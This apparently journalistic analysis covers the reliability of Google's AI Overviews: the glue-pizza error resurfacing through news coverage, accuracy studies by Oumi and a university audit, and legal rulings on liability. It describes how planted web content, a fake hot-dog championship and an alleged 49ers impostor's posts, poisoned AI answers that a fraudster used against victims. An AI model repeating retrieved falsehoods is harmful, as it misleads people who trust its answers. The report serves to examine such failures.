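The limit on user-generated content addresses the glue answer most directly, since the joke came from a forum. The limit on satire would help only if the software could recognize a deadpan comment as satire, which it had just failed to do. Detecting nonsensical questions wouldn't have helped, because the question about pizza was sensible. Showing fewer AI Overviews prevents bad answers, but it doesn't make the system any better at telling jokes from real advice.

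Without error rates from Google, outsiders have had to judge the changes by how often the summaries appeared, which sites they cited and what mistakes people could still find.

### Fewer AI Overviews

AI Overviews seem to have become much rarer, though outside estimates of the drop vary. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, reported an estimate from BrightEdge, a content marketing company, that the share of searches showing one had fallen from 84 percent to 15 percent. Google objected that BrightEdge had tracked a narrow, unrepresentative set of queries and included people who had opted out of the feature.

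The objection looks fair, at least for the 84 percent figure. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) put the early figure at 27 percent and the mid-June figure at 11 percent. BrightEdge's June data, reported by The Verge, fell from 11 percent at the start of the month to 7 percent at the end, and Google disputed those numbers too. All the estimates show a fall, but it could be about 60 percent or more than 80 percent, depending on which starting figure is right.

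BrightEdge also found that AI Overviews were citing Reddit and Quora, a question-and-answer site, far less than before. This is the best early evidence that the limit on user-generated content had an effect, though it comes from the same disputed data. If the effect was real, it doesn't seem to have lasted. Reddit was the most-cited site in the analytics firm Profound's figures, which begin that August.

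### The glue comes back

The glue advice returned within two weeks of Google's post because of a journalist's stunt. On 24 May Katie Notopoulos had made the pizza for Business Insider's *Google AI said to put glue in pizza* (2024). She mixed an eighth of a cup of white school glue into about half a cup of sauce and baked the pizza at 450 degrees for 12 minutes. It tasted "kind of OK", and the cheese stayed on. Notopoulos warns readers several times, partly in capital letters, not to try this.

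Google had by then stopped showing AI Overviews for the searches that had produced the original advice, according to 9to5Google. But Colin McMillen, a developer who used to work at Google, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and posted a screenshot of the result on the social network Bluesky. The AI Overview suggested an eighth of a cup and cited Notopoulos. The Verge's *mm delicious glue* reports that the same search, run on 11 June, gave the same advice, so the screenshot was not a fake.

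A day later, reporters at Fortune, 9to5Google and Android Authority could no longer get an AI Overview about glue on pizza. Google had apparently switched off AI Overviews for a whole group of similar searches. But when Android Authority tried McMillen's search, Google's older feature, the featured snippet, still highlighted "an eighth of a cup" from a recent news article.

The answer The Verge got probably came from retrieval rather than training, although its reporter joked that Google's AI "is training on our good time". Notopoulos's article was only 18 days old at the time, so Google would have had to collect it, train a model on it and put that model into its search engine in less than three weeks. With retrieval, the system only needed to find the article in Google's index, and the AI Overview linked to it. This makes retrieval a more likely explanation for the May answer too, since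 the same feature was now taking the same measurement from a page it had fetched, but it doesn't prove how the Reddit comment reached that answer.

News coverage of a mistake can lead a search engine to repeat it because of how people phrase their searches. The query "How much glue to add to pizza" implies that some amount is right. The correct answer is none, but cooks had never needed to write that down, so there was a data void. By June, the pages that best matched the query were articles about Google's error, and many of them repeated the measurement. Notopoulos had written that "Google said to use 1/8 cup of glue". The AI Overview repeated the amount but left out the context showing that she was reporting an error, just as the May answer had left out the clues that the Reddit comment was a joke.

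Roytburg compares this to "Google bombing", a prank from the 2000s in which people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it became the top result for that phrase. The comparison fits the mechanism, but unlike the pranksters, the journalists weren't trying to fool Google. Roytburg also suggests that more articles about bad answers will produce more bad answers. That could happen, but it happened only once in the glue case, and Google stopped it in about a day.

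McMillen's query was a fair test of the announced changes. Business Insider is a news site, so a limit on forum posts wouldn't have excluded the article. The detection of nonsensical queries should have caught the search but didn't. But almost everyone who typed those words in June 2024 had already heard the story, so the answer was unlikely to hurt anyone.

### How accurate were they later?

The best-known later test of AI Overviews was run by Oumi, an AI startup, at the request of The New York Times. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85 percent in October 2025 to 91 percent in February 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 searches each time. Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions during the first test and had upgraded to Gemini 3 by the second.

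The searches came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test language models. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the procedure. Oumi's software ran each search, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and copied the passages it cited. The language model GPT-5 compared the answer with the known one, and a model Oumi had built checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

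Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about 3 percent of their SimpleQA results on Google's preferred alternative, a fact-checked set of about a quarter of the same questions. That is a good answer to the complaint about errors, but it doesn't address the one about realism, since the smaller set contains the same sort of question.

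The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed. OpenAI also designed the test for models without web access. The hard questions raise Google's error rate and its access to the web lowers it, so the 9 percent is a poor estimate of how often ordinary searches go wrong. The improvement between the two rounds is more informative because Oumi used the same questions each time.

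The Times article used Oumi's results to estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is about 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. Another study found that 13.7 percent of trending searches did in 2026. If that rate holds for all searches, the figure drops to about 7 million, and it would drop further if ordinary searches are easier than SimpleQA.

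Oumi's other main result was that the links had become less useful for checking an answer. Among correct answers, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from about 42 percent to about 60 percent. The Times reported the rise as 37 percent to 56 percent, but Webb's breakdown shows that those figures are shares of all the AI Overviews, correct or not, from only 158 searches.

With so few searches, sampling error alone means the increase could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 30 percentage points, even if the two rounds are treated as separate random samples. They weren't random, because Oumi kept only searches whose citations all pointed to a specific passage that its software could find. Links probably did get worse, but the exact size of the change is unreliable.

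Most of the AI Overviews with an unsupported claim still answered the question correctly, but a reader who follows the links can't confirm the claim. Others gave a wrong answer as well. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google said 1987 instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening, a vague travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

### Why another study found fewer unsupported claims

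*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the 2026 audit in which 11 percent of claims failed, used more ordinary searches. Three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis collected Google's trending queries every day from 13 March to 21 April and ran 55,393 searches. An AI Overview appeared in 7,583 of them.

| | Oumi, February 2026 | *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Hard factual questions | Trending queries, about half of them on sports |
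| AI Overviews checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Claims checked | 4,876 | 98,020 |
| Evidence for each claim | The cited passages | The full text of the cited pages |
| Unsupported claims | 33 percent | 11 percent |
| AI Overviews with full support | 39 percent, counting only correct answers | 42 percent |

Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap between 33 and 11 percent. Dozens of sites cover a big basketball game, while an obscure SimpleQA fact may appear on very few pages. The rules for evidence also differ. If a cited page backs up a claim two paragraphs below the highlighted passage, the audit would count the claim as supported, but Oumi's method would not. The audit also accepted claims that its sources supported only vaguely, but rejecting those would raise its figure only to about 15 percent.

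Other features of the audit make its figure too high. Its software didn't open pages on Reddit, Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, so it counted a claim as a failure if the only support was there. If every claim that might have had such support did, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. The software also wrongly counted some weather forecasts as failures, because the pages had changed by the time it read them.

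The audit and Oumi's test found similar shares of fully supported AI Overviews, mainly because the Overviews in the audit were longer. They contained about 13 claims each, compared with about three in Oumi's test, and a single unsupported claim means an Overview isn't fully supported.

The two studies also give different impressions of Reddit. In Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most-cited source and Reddit the fourth, but Reddit supplied only 0.87 percent of citations in the audit. Social media and other user-generated sites made up 14 percent of the audit's citations, compared with 50 percent of the ordinary links on the same results pages. The researchers read this difference as a deliberate choice by Google, which would fit the limit it announced in 2024. But nobody ran the same audit before the limit, so the audit can't show a change.

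Neither study tests whether Google can recognize a joke. SimpleQA consists of questions with serious answers, and the audit measures only whether an AI Overview agrees with its sources. Only 71 of the audit's AI Overviews came from searches about food and drink.

### Jokes and planted stories

The evidence on jokes is mostly informal. In April 2025, people noticed that Google would explain idioms they had just invented. Notopoulos tried "you can't fit a duck in a pencil" and got an explanation. This was almost 11 months after Google had announced better detection of nonsensical queries. A Google spokeswoman said that for such "false premise" searches, the system looks for the most relevant results in the limited material available.

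By December Notopoulos had changed her mind about the feature. In Business Insider's *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (2025), she describes testing it with a fake idiom, "you can't tell a yak not to dance", which Google correctly called "not a common, established idiom". She now often used AI Overviews instead of ordinary search results, and wrote that it "brings me no joy to admit this". One reporter's habits and a single fake idiom are weak evidence that Google's changes worked, but Notopoulos had enjoyed mocking the feature, and her new view fits the improvement that Oumi measured between October 2025 and February 2026.

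Planting a false story was still easy. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post claiming to have won a nonexistent hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google listed Germain first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs, according to The Star. Google replied that most examples like this are "unrealistic searches", much as it had in 2024. That defense is partly fair here, because Germain invented the subject and then searched for it.

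Google's changes did not work in a fraud case that US prosecutors brought in 2026. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that the FBI alleges a man from Oregon posed as a football player for the San Francisco 49ers. He and an accomplice allegedly took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document, his false social media posts meant that "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player. He also allegedly posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that repeated the lie.

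These are allegations, and the quoted passage doesn't establish that the man meant to manipulate Google's AI. He may have posted the lies to impress women and found the AI Overview useful afterwards. Either way, the harm is much more serious than anything the glue answer is known to have caused. Looking up a stranger before giving them money is sensible, but here doing so could make the lie more convincing.

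### Who is responsible for a false answer?

In June 2026, news outlets reported that a Munich court had held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words, and adds that the decision could affect every AI answer engine "if it holds". Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) calls the judgment ground-breaking and notes that courts have rarely ruled on such questions.

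The court's view matches how an AI Overview looks to a reader, and would make it harder for Google to blame the source page for a false statement. It wouldn't necessarily make Google liable for the glue answer, though. Bad cooking advice is a different legal problem from a false claim about a person or a company, and nobody seems to have suffered harm from the answer that a court could compensate.

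Another German court later ruled on AI Mode, a separate part of Google's search engine in which AI writes longer answers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor whom AI Mode had confused with another former professor, wrongly attributing to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. On 28 August 2026, the day he learned of the text, the doctor asked Google to delete it, and Google told him it would take no action. The regional court in Aachen then issued an injunction against the false answers.
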